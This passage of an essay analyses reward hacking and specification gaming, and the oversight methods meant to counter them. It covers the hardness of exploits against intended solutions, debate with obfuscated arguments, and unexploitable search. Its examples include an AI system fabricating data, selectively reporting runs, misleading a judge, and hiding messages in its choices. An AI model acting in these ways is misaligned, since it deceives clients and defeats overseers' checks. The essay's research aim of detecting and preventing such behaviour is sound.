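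Even and colleagues describe a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Its subroutine takes two formulas and, if exactly one of them can be made true, correctly identifies which. The main program makes two copies of its formula, sets the first variable to true in one and false in the other, and uses the subroutine to choose which copy to keep. It then does the same for each remaining variable. If both copies can be made true, either choice is fine. If neither can, no settings could have made the original formula true, and the program detects this when it checks the finished settings. The program doesn't have to avoid these two cases, because no answer about them can do any harm. A designer could similarly try to make it harmless to label a borderline output either way.

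### Making doubtful outputs expensive

Call an accepted output *clearly intended* if every acceptable labelling counts it as an intended solution. Let K be the lowest cost of any clearly intended output, and let D be the lowest cost of any other accepted output, whether it is borderline or clearly an exploit. The hardness comparison holds under every acceptable labelling if

D > K.

To see why, take any acceptable labelling. None of its exploits is clearly intended, so C(E) is at least D. Its intended solutions include all the clearly intended ones, so C(I) is at most K. Therefore C(E) ≥ D > K ≥ C(I). The same argument works for a designer who wants exploits to be at least k times as hard as intended solutions, if D ≥ k × K.

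The condition is also necessary if counting all the borderline outputs as exploits is acceptable. Under that labelling, C(E) equals D and C(I) equals K, so the comparison holds only if D > K. Even if that labelling is too strict to accept, some acceptable labelling must count the easiest borderline output as an exploit, or that output wouldn't be borderline. The comparison therefore fails under at least one acceptable labelling whenever D is no higher than K.

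Suppose the designer of the research task now requires the system to register its study design in advance and has the laboratory log every run automatically. Selective reporting becomes much more work, because the system has to explain away nineteen logged runs. The system also has to get a trivial variation past a reviewer who asks what the study will add. These new levels of effort, like the old ones, are invented.

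| Accepted report | New cost in hours | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A sound small study | 20 | Clearly intended |
| A trivial variation on a known experiment | 40 | Borderline |
| Selective reporting of the best of 20 runs | 45 | Borderline |
| Fabricated data | 60 | Clear exploit |
| An ambitious new study | 80 | Clearly intended |

K is 20 hours and D is 40, so the condition holds. Under the three labellings from the earlier example, the quickest exploit takes 60, 45 or 40 hours, depending on how strict the labelling is, while the quickest intended solution always takes 20. Even under the strictest labelling, the exploit takes twice as long. The committee doesn't need to resolve its disagreement about selective reporting, because the condition holds under all three labellings.

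The designer also doesn't need to know where borderline outputs end and clear exploits begin, since D covers both. They do need at least one output that takes little work and that nobody would dispute, and they must know enough about which outputs are doubtful to be sure that none takes 20 hours or less. For a margin of two, every doubtful output must take at least 40 hours. This is a much weaker requirement than a sharp line, and it probably suits many ordinary programming tasks, where an honest solution takes little work and the disputes are about elaborate workarounds.

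### How good is the cheapest output that passes?

A designer could also rate outputs instead of sorting them into exploits and intended solutions. If every accepted output has some value to the client, the designer can choose a threshold t and ask whether outputs worth less than t are harder to produce than outputs worth t or more.

Suppose one accepted output is easier to produce than all the others, and let v be its value. As with labels, the result depends only on which group contains this easiest output, so exploits are harder than the intended solution exactly when the threshold t is no higher than v. A designer who knows v knows the result for every threshold, and the question becomes how good the easiest accepted output is.

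Here are some invented values for the client who wants to know whether a drug works. Zero means the client would be just as well off with no report.

| Accepted report | Value to the client |
|---|---|
| Fabricated data | −80 |
| Selective reporting of the best of 20 runs | −10 |
| A trivial variation on a known experiment | 5 |
| A sound small study | 50 |
| An ambitious new study | 90 |

Before the designer introduced registration and logging, the selective report was the easiest to produce, so v was −10 and the client would have been better off with no report. Now v is 50. The comparison therefore holds for any threshold up to 50, including zero, but it fails for a client who requires a report worth at least 60.

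Zero is a natural threshold. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar one called *baseline value*, the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI agent. Anything lower is harmful, but the harm may be small, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad an outcome is, they add *orthogonal value*, the value of a world arranged without regard to anyone's preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, such a world might be a map filled with random blocks. In one of their small examples, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone about half of what people had gained.

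Another possible threshold is the performance of an existing system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, who start with a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. They call this reward hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, a system that finds an odd trick but still outperforms the reference policy doesn't show that the reward is hackable.

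Researchers can also measure the value of passing outputs without deciding which are exploits. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems with automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing AI-written changes they reviewed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The changes came from agents of 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to revise their work in response to comments as a human developer would. Some of the rejected changes may have been exploits and others merely poor work, but a designer can use the figure to judge whether the tests are good enough without separating the two.

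### When two rewards disagree

A stricter use of a value scale requires that a higher score from the checker never means a lower value to the client. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), the source of the standard definition of a hackable pair of rewards, examines when this requirement can be met.

In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, leaving out the kitchen is harmless, because a higher score never means less value to the owner. It can do harm if the robot can also choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with 80% probability scores 0.8 on average and is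 worth 1.8. Switching from this second policy to cleaning only the attic therefore raises the robot's score but leaves the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards avoid such disagreements only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. Looking only at policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't help. If the robot has a finite list of policies, as when it cannot randomise, there is a safe reward with a different ranking, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* identifies.

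This rules out almost any checker that omits part of what the client wants. Hardness-based specification requires less, because the checker can misrank outputs that are hard to produce as long as the easiest accepted output to produce is good. Skalse and colleagues also think their definition may be too strict, because it counts disagreements about policies that training would never find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They suggest weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to run into it. How hard an output is to produce is a rough measure of that likelihood.

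But what training finds can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes how much hacking a set of policies makes possible from what a particular algorithm discovers, which also depends on its search method and budget. Suppose the research system gets better at inventing consistent laboratory records, and the time needed for fabrication drops from 60 hours to 15. The accepted report that takes the least time is now the fabricated one, and v falls from 50 to −80, although neither the checker nor the client has changed. A designer would have to measure v again whenever the system became more capable.

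Tolerating small disagreements makes some guarantees possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents that plan using an approximate model of the world, and ignores any reversal smaller than a chosen amount. If rewards run from 0 to 1 per step and the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.001, the reversals an agent can cause are at most about 0.1 when it plans about 10 steps ahead, and at most about 10 when it plans 100 steps ahead. This result could help a designer whose reward measures what the client wants and who is unsure only about the agent's model of the world.

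### Penalising only unambiguously worse answers

Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring either one. A client may hesitate to call a trivial variation an exploit but still be certain that the sound small study is better. Christiano relies on this when he suggests, in the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that training penalise a policy only for unambiguously worse answers.

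Christiano (2021), in *A problem and three ideas*, explains why doubtful labels are dangerous. If the training data contain predictable mistakes, a policy that imitates the labellers will reproduce them and fit the data better than an honest one. Suppose the honest policy takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the imitator, but gives each mistaken label a probability of one in a thousand, while the imitator predicts it with near certainty. Encoding each mistake takes about 10 more bits with the honest policy than with the imitator, so 100 mistakes, or 0.01% of a million training examples, are enough to cancel the honest policy's advantage.

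Keeping only the "slam dunk" comparisons should remove many of these mistakes. Christiano hopes only for labels whose mistakes the model can't detect. If a labeller overlooks a chair hidden behind another, and the model doesn't know the chair is there either, the mistake doesn't teach the model to imitate people.

This is good advice for collecting training data, but on its own it leaves borderline outputs unpenalised. With the original effort levels, a designer who penalised only clear exploits would eliminate fabrication and still get selective reporting, which takes the least effort. Comparisons could eliminate selective reporting too, if everyone agreed it was worse than the small study, but the result depends on which reports the judges compare.

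Suppose judges call one report unambiguously worse than another only if it leaves out at least ten more of the twenty runs. If they compare each new draft with the previous one, the system can leave out one more run each time and go from none to nineteen without a penalty. If they compare every draft with a report that leaves out nothing, the system is penalized once it leaves out ten. A fixed, clearly intended example is therefore much safer than a moving one, though the system can still leave out nine runs without a penalty. Christiano thought the proposal still had many problems and was not sure they could be solved.

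The margin condition and Christiano's suggestion also seem to conflict, since the condition requires doubtful outputs to be hard to produce and Christiano doesn't want to penalise them. A designer can reconcile the two by making doubtful outputs harder to produce without anyone having to judge them. For example, an automatic log makes omitted runs harder to hide from any reader, and it doesn't require anyone to label reports.

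### Back to useful research

All these methods have trouble with outputs that nobody foresaw. Even after the designer introduced logging and registration, the system could still produce the 10-hour report based on simulated patients by registering the simulation as its design and logging every simulated run. If informed people disagree about whether this counts as testing the drug, D falls from 40 to 10 and the margin condition fails. The value of the report that takes the least time also becomes uncertain, because nobody has yet worked out what such simulations are worth. Because of open texture, a designer can't rule this out by defining known outputs more carefully.

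Developers could instead have the expert accept only designs from an approved list. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that preventing reward hacking means limiting either the available policies or how hard training optimises, unless developers give up optimising rewards. A short list would make the margin condition much easier to check, but the expert would have to reject any brilliant design that wasn't on it. The system's task would then be to carry out approved studies well, which is only part of doing useful research.

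It may also be unclear where doubt begins. A designer can allow for this by treating every questionable output as borderline, but that works only if some output that takes little work remains beyond question. Suppose a statistician objects that the small study has too few patients to be useful, and some informed people agree. The ambitious study is then the only clearly intended report, so K rises from 20 hours to 80. The small study is now borderline, so D drops to 20. The comparison passed comfortably before this one reasonable objection, and now it clearly fails. Sorting doesn't have this problem, because nobody could raise a similar objection to a program that puts every list in order.

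A value scale avoids the need to say where doubt begins, but the client may not have one. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could specify their preferences given enough time, and are uncertain because they haven't done so yet. That is plausible for someone with a particular Minecraft city in mind, but the value of a research report may depend on what other scientists later do with it, and two clients may want different things from the same study.

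A designer could respond by using several scales at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains a system against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. For the research task, the designer could require that, on every scale a reasonable client might use, the accepted report that takes the least effort to produce is better than no report. The small study would probably pass. Selective reporting would fail if it were the easiest, because it misleads a client who wants to know whether the drug works. People could still dispute which scales were reasonable, but they would only need to rate the easiest accepted report.

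Finally, the safeguards may make honest work take longer. In the example, registration and logging add nothing to the small study's 20 hours. If they added 22, the study would take 42 hours, and the trivial variation, at 40, would again be the quickest report to produce. The safeguards would keep honest work quicker only if they added less than 20 hours to it. Requiring the trivial variation to take at least twice as long as the study would leave no room for any increase.

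Difficult questions make this worse. The effort a sound study takes depends on what the client wants to know, while the effort a doubtful shortcut takes may depend mostly on how closely someone checks. If a question takes 2,000 hours to answer properly, a log that makes selective reporting take 45 hours is almost useless. The designer would have to make every doubtful report take more than 2,000 hours, including those nobody has thought of.

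## Can judges or randomisation take the place of the line?

A designer who can't foresee every doubtful shortcut could judge each one when it appears. Tax law is a useful comparison because some taxpayers also look for ways to meet the wording of a requirement without doing what lawmakers intended.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, so drivers know in advance exactly what they may not do. A ban on dangerous driving is a standard, and a court has to decide afterwards whether a particular driver broke it.

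Much of tax law consists of detailed rules, which leave gaps. *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), from the UK tax authority HMRC, describes a scheme for avoiding tax on a second home's gain in value. The owner put the house into a trust, and the trustees let someone live there as a main residence. They then returned the house to the owner, using a tax relief meant for main residences. Parliament closed this loophole in 2003.

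Ten years later, Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule, which is really a standard. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, a tax arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". That depends on circumstances such as whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether any steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

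Lawyers call this the "double reasonableness" test. The judge decides whether someone could reasonably think the arrangement was reasonable. If so, it is not abusive, even if the judge thinks it was unreasonable.

Judges who give the benefit of the doubt can accept even an arrangement that exploits a flaw in the rules. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2022), an independent body that gives opinions on suspected abuse, found it reasonable to repay a company's loan to one of its participators, such as a shareholder, through a series of transactions between related companies. Taxation's *Has the GAAR panel reached the limit of its powers* reports that, in a case about loans of this type, the panel found the arrangement reasonable even though it thought the arrangement went against the law's policy and exploited a shortcoming. The panel does reject other schemes. In July 2026, it found that one involving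 disguised pay was not a reasonable course of action.

For the five research reports, this test would probably give the lenient labelling. Someone could reasonably accept selective reporting if the client wanted a promising lead, so only fabrication would count as an exploit. The easiest exploit would then take 60 hours and the easiest intended solution 12, but the system would still hand in the best of twenty runs. A designer could instead reject anything that someone could reasonably call an exploit. Courts have good reasons not to penalise people in doubtful cases, but those reasons apply much less to a system's draft report.

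### What a standard costs

A standard's great advantage is that it can cover schemes nobody had thought of when Parliament passed it. This helps with open texture, since the designer doesn't have to anticipate a report based on simulated patients. Someone still has to rule on that report, but only once it exists.

The double reasonableness test also moves the line instead of removing it, because someone has to decide which views are reasonable. HMRC excludes the view that good drafting is the government's job and taxpayers may therefore freely exploit badly drafted laws, though it accepts that this view may be common. The equivalent view for an AI system would be that anything that passes the tests is fair. A designer would probably exclude that view too, but would then be deciding what counts as an exploit.

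Relying on judges makes outcomes harder to predict. The general anti-abuse rule has no clearance system, so taxpayers have to judge their own arrangements when they fill in a tax return. Since 2016 they have also faced specific penalties if HMRC successfully applies the rule against them. HMRC's *Part D* makes the standard easier to predict by giving worked examples of arrangements that might and might not be abusive. The panel's published opinions also help. Tax Adviser notes that courts must take these opinions into account but need not follow them.

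A designer who relies on later rulings has a similar problem. The set of exploits, E, includes whatever the judges will reject, so nobody can establish C(E) before training. The designer can estimate it from rulings on sample outputs, but the estimate may miss the one easy exploit that matters.

Judging each case also takes time. According to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, three panel members consider each tax case and normally give an opinion within 60 days of receiving all the material. If three people each spent only an hour on each of 100,000 training outputs, the work would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years for one person working full-time. Developers therefore train reward models to imitate human judges, or ask other AI systems to judge.

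### When the judge is the checker

Suppose the judge's approval is the only test an output must pass. If that approval also determines what the designer intended, exploits are impossible. C(E) is then infinite and the hardness comparison always holds, but the comparison doesn't protect against a judge who approves fabricated data.

The comparison is useful only if the judge can make mistakes. An exploit is then an output that the judge wrongly approves, and the question is whether honest work is easier than misleading the judge. AISI suggests modelling a judge's mistakes as the result of seeing only part of the situation or having less computing time than the system.

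But "wrongly" implies a correct verdict that the judge missed. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that theorists of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, assume that a function encodes people's true preferences. The function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. This is like the epistemicist's hidden boundary, except that an AI can find it. The assumption is sensible when the question is whether a program has a bug, but there may be no such function for whether a client should accept a report that omits seven runs.

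### Debate and hidden flaws

Debate is meant to help a judge reach the correct verdict when there is one. One AI system defends an answer, and another tries to refute it. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole answer, because the debaters narrow their disagreement until it is small enough for the judge to settle. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dispute about a large piece of software comes down to which version of a library is running, and a person can check that quickly.

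There is some evidence that debate helps human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed beforehand, so that debate wouldn't be credited with answers they already knew. Debate did not help the weaker AI judges, which is a problem for developers, who would like to use them because human judges are slow.

The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When their power is limited, a dishonest debater can use an *obfuscated argument*, which breaks an easy question into parts so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. In the standard example, x is a very large product of two primes, and a fast test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and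 says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but finding it means locating a factor of x, which may be far beyond either debater.

If the debaters keep dividing the disputed range into ten, an opponent who guesses has a one in 100,000 chance of picking the range that contains the factor five rounds in a row.

UK AISI concludes in its alignment research agenda that honesty can be "intractably harder than deception in some debate games". A dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument in polynomial time (the work grows moderately with the size of the problem), while an honest one may need exponential time to refute it. The exploit is therefore easier than the intended solution, even though the line between them is clear, since the number x is not prime and both debaters know it.

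### What prover-estimator debate assumes

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, the honest debater does not have to find the mistake. The *prover* divides a claim into smaller ones, and the *estimator* only has to give the probability that each is true. After the opening round, the prover earns reward by correctly saying whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

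Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can do little better than pick a claim at random. That claim is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake in the same way in the next round, the error falls to about one point. A prover therefore gains very little from a mistake that it can't find.

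An honest prover can count on winning only if it knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up and human judgement is right about the claims at the bottom. Its argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the conclusion. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability because the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error.

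Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with studies of a drug. Suppose 60 of 90 studies have positive results, meaning that the drug worked. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If exactly 15 are wrong, chosen at random, each of the 60 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear. The stability number ρ is 100% divided by that 25%, which is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are positive, one error removes the majority, so each of the 50 needs only a 2% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 50.

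Stability is easier to achieve for a conclusion with plenty of independent evidence than for a list of requirements that must all hold. If a research report fails when it misses any one of ten requirements, ρ is 10, and one doubtful requirement is enough to put the whole verdict in doubt.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to ensure that honest provers win. Without it, a dishonest prover still loses on average, but an honest one with a delicate argument may lose too. This failure errs on the side of caution, but it could make honest work impossible to reward on some questions. The estimator may also need a lot of computing power. The theorem's limit on its computation includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 with two claims and about a billion with ten.

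*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee for the same class of problems. The second debater may either show that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins at once, or challenge one of the smaller claims. If the first debater falsely says that two-thirds of papers support a claim, at least a quarter of the papers it relies on must not support it. Challenging one at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. Over three rounds the chance falls to one in 64, so about 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching it. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, checking everything over three levels would mean looking at nearly a million claims.

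Honesty is then the best strategy on each individual question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on these problems if it can ask people for verdicts but can't use any knowledge of how they reach them.

Their running example is an AI system doing social-science research. One unstated requirement is that it should not calculate hundreds of statistics and then pick the most surprising one to analyse. This is similar to reporting the best of twenty runs, and a debate could be very good at revealing the other nineteen. But the theory still assumes that the judge has a yes-or-no answer to whether leaving them out was acceptable.

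UK AISI recognises that judges may be systematically wrong. In the discussion of its agenda, a member of the team suggests assuming that people give wrong answers to some small, unknown share of questions. A debate would then end in uncertainty if changing the answers to that share could change the result. This might also suit borderline reports, because the debate could end without a verdict. Someone would still have to say how large the share of wrong answers might be.

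### Many good answers

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when a debate reaches the right verdict, debaters can choose among several correct arguments and use that choice for other purposes. A system has the same freedom whenever a task has many good solutions. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) try to limit what a system can do with that freedom instead of trying to pick out one intended solution.

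Pfau and Irving call the choices that the reward leaves open *free parameters*. Suppose a client asks which experiment to run next, and eight plans would score equally well. A system with a hidden aim could always choose the plan that served that aim. It could also use the choice to send information, since picking one of eight plans conveys three bits. Over 1,000 such questions, that adds up to 3,000 bits, even though every answer looks good on its own. Pfau and Irving are concerned with harm that builds up like this, in settings where no single bad answer is a catastrophe.

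If the system chose at random among equally good plans, its choices would serve no hidden aim and carry no message. Developers can reward randomness directly, but a system can then earn the reward by varying things that don't matter, such as variable names in a program. Pfau and Irving also expect that finding the ideal random policy will be intractable in most cases.

They instead propose a game between two AI players:

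1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier, which labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the classifier, produces an output.
3. If the classifier doesn't label Alice's output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only by producing an output that scores about as well and that the classifier doesn't label evil.

Suppose there are four equally good plans. If Alice always picks the first, Bob can label it evil, offer the second and win every time. If Alice picks at random, Bob does best by labelling all but one of the plans evil, and wins three-quarters of the time. Any pattern in Alice's choices helps Bob, because Bob can label every plan evil except the one Alice picks least often. With unlimited computing power, Alice therefore chooses uniformly at random among all high-scoring outputs.

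Pfau and Irving start with the modest aim of making at most half of Alice's outputs bad. For this they need the *symmetric solutions assumption*, that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar score. This would be true if every bad output were a good one with a subtle flaw that could be removed without lowering the score much. But each bad output also needs its own good counterpart. If three bad plans were all flawed versions of the same good plan, choosing uniformly among the four plans would produce a bad one three-quarters of the time.

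### Why random hash constraints fail

A standard way in computer science to force a random choice among solutions is to accept only those whose hash, or fingerprint, begins with k zeros. On average this keeps one solution in 2ᵏ. With k = 3, about one of the eight research plans would remain, leaving the system no choice.

Larger solution spaces need a larger k, and Pfau and Irving estimate that k might be in the thousands for a long program, where even spacing and comments leave room for choice. The only general way to find a solution with the right hash is to keep trying candidates. This takes about a million attempts with k = 20 but about 10³⁰¹ with k = 1,000, so honest work becomes impossible too. AISI adds that a hash of the text restricts its wording rather than its substance. A designer would have to isolate the choices that matter before restricting them.

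The game may handle this better if Bob is limited to classifiers that a short prompt can define, as Pfau and Irving suggest. A short prompt can describe a preference for experiments of a certain kind, but not an arbitrary renaming of every variable, so Alice would only need to randomise over things that are easy to describe. This helps only if short prompts can describe everything that matters for safety.

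### Is half good enough?

A commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved system worse. If Alice always produced good outputs, Bob could choose a classifier that labelled good outputs evil. Alice would then have to produce bad outputs about half the time to avoid being predictable. The commenter saw no way to reduce that rate to nearly zero and thought the proposal failed as a result.

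The authors replied that half is a pessimistic figure, because if most high-scoring outputs are good, choosing among them at random will nearly always give a good one. They also expected Bob to prefer narrow classifiers to a broad one that labelled all good outputs evil, and thought that an output serving many harmful aims would usually look bad enough to lose reward.

They then distinguished several levels of safety. The weakest is that Alice covers a wide range of reasonable answers. A stronger one is that her bad answers don't all serve the same hidden aim. Suppose an aim requires one particular choice out of four on each of ten questions. If Alice chose uniformly at random, she would achieve it about once in a million attempts, even if bad answers were common. The strongest is that bad answers of every kind are rare, and the authors doubted that the game could ensure this for hidden weaknesses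 in code. This is a reasonable defence of the game against harm that needs coordination, but the objection still holds for anyone who wants few bad outputs.

Alice also has to be able to randomise. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), six models played a version of matching pennies, a game in which predictable players lose. Without a randomiser, they were predictable enough for an opponent to gain 16% to 56% over its equilibrium payoff. Giving them one reduced the gain to at most about 14%. Training on Pfau and Irving's game, which these models did not have, might teach them to randomise better, but the simplest remedy is to give Alice a source of random numbers.

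Pfau and Irving reported no experiments. They said they would be fairly confident in the method if it could quickly restore a normal rate of vulnerabilities in a model trained to write vulnerable code.

### Staying close to human work

The commenter preferred to keep the system close to what people would do. At various points in a task, a person would take over and continue the work as effectively and safely as possible. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and training would penalise the system for departing from them. The penalty is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the system takes a step half the time and people take it 40% of the time, that step adds about 0.2 bits to the penalty. If people take it once in a thousand times, it adds about 4.5 bits.

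This method directly discourages strange actions, whereas the game only spreads out the system's choices. The authors replied that the method would hold the system back once the system was more capable than people, and that it requires new work from skilled humans throughout training. They accepted that it might be the better method if such people were cheap to hire.

Imitation also replaces the line between intended solutions and exploits with a line between usual and unusual behaviour. If many human researchers report selectively, a system that does the same will receive only a small penalty. A brilliant new study design would receive a large one, as Move 37 would have if AlphaGo's designers had penalised it for playing unlike a human. The instruction to work safely and effectively may reduce the problem of selective reporting, but the people who continue the work then have to decide what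 "safely and effectively" means.

### Where bad outputs come back in

Playing Pfau and Irving's game doesn't require anyone to say which outputs are really bad, since Bob's labels don't have to match anyone's idea of evil. But judging how well the game has worked does require such an idea. Suppose the expert gives all five research reports the same score, and Alice chooses among them uniformly at random.

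| What counts as an exploit | Share of Alice's reports that are exploits |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | 20% |
| Fabrication and selective reporting | 40% |
| Fabrication, selective reporting and the trivial variation | 60% |

Under the strictest labelling, the game does not achieve even its modest aim, because there are three exploits and only two good reports to pair with them.

A share is at least less fragile than a minimum. If there were 1,000 acceptable reports instead of five, relabelling one would change the share by a tenth of a percentage point, but it could still reverse the hardness comparison. Relabelling a whole category, such as every report that omits a run, could still change the share a lot.

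The judge also determines which outputs are in the pool. Pfau and Irving give the example of a system that gives sound research advice but never mentions a problem the client has overlooked. The commenter pointed out that a judge who could recognise the problem would prefer an answer that mentioned it, so the two answers wouldn't score equally. Pfau and Irving replied that the problem might be hard to explain, or might show up only across many answers. So what the judge can see determines whether the system has a free choice or is giving a worse answer.

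The outcome of this game also depends on how hard each report is to produce. Choosing uniformly among the five reports would take Alice an average of 37 hours, and Pfau and Irving say it isn't clear how well the game works when computing power is limited. Suppose neither player can spend more than 12 hours. With the original effort levels, the selective report is then the only one either player can produce. Bob can label it evil but can't offer an alternative, so Alice wins by always handing in the best of twenty runs. Whether that is a good result depends, as it did at the start, on how the designer labels the easiest report.
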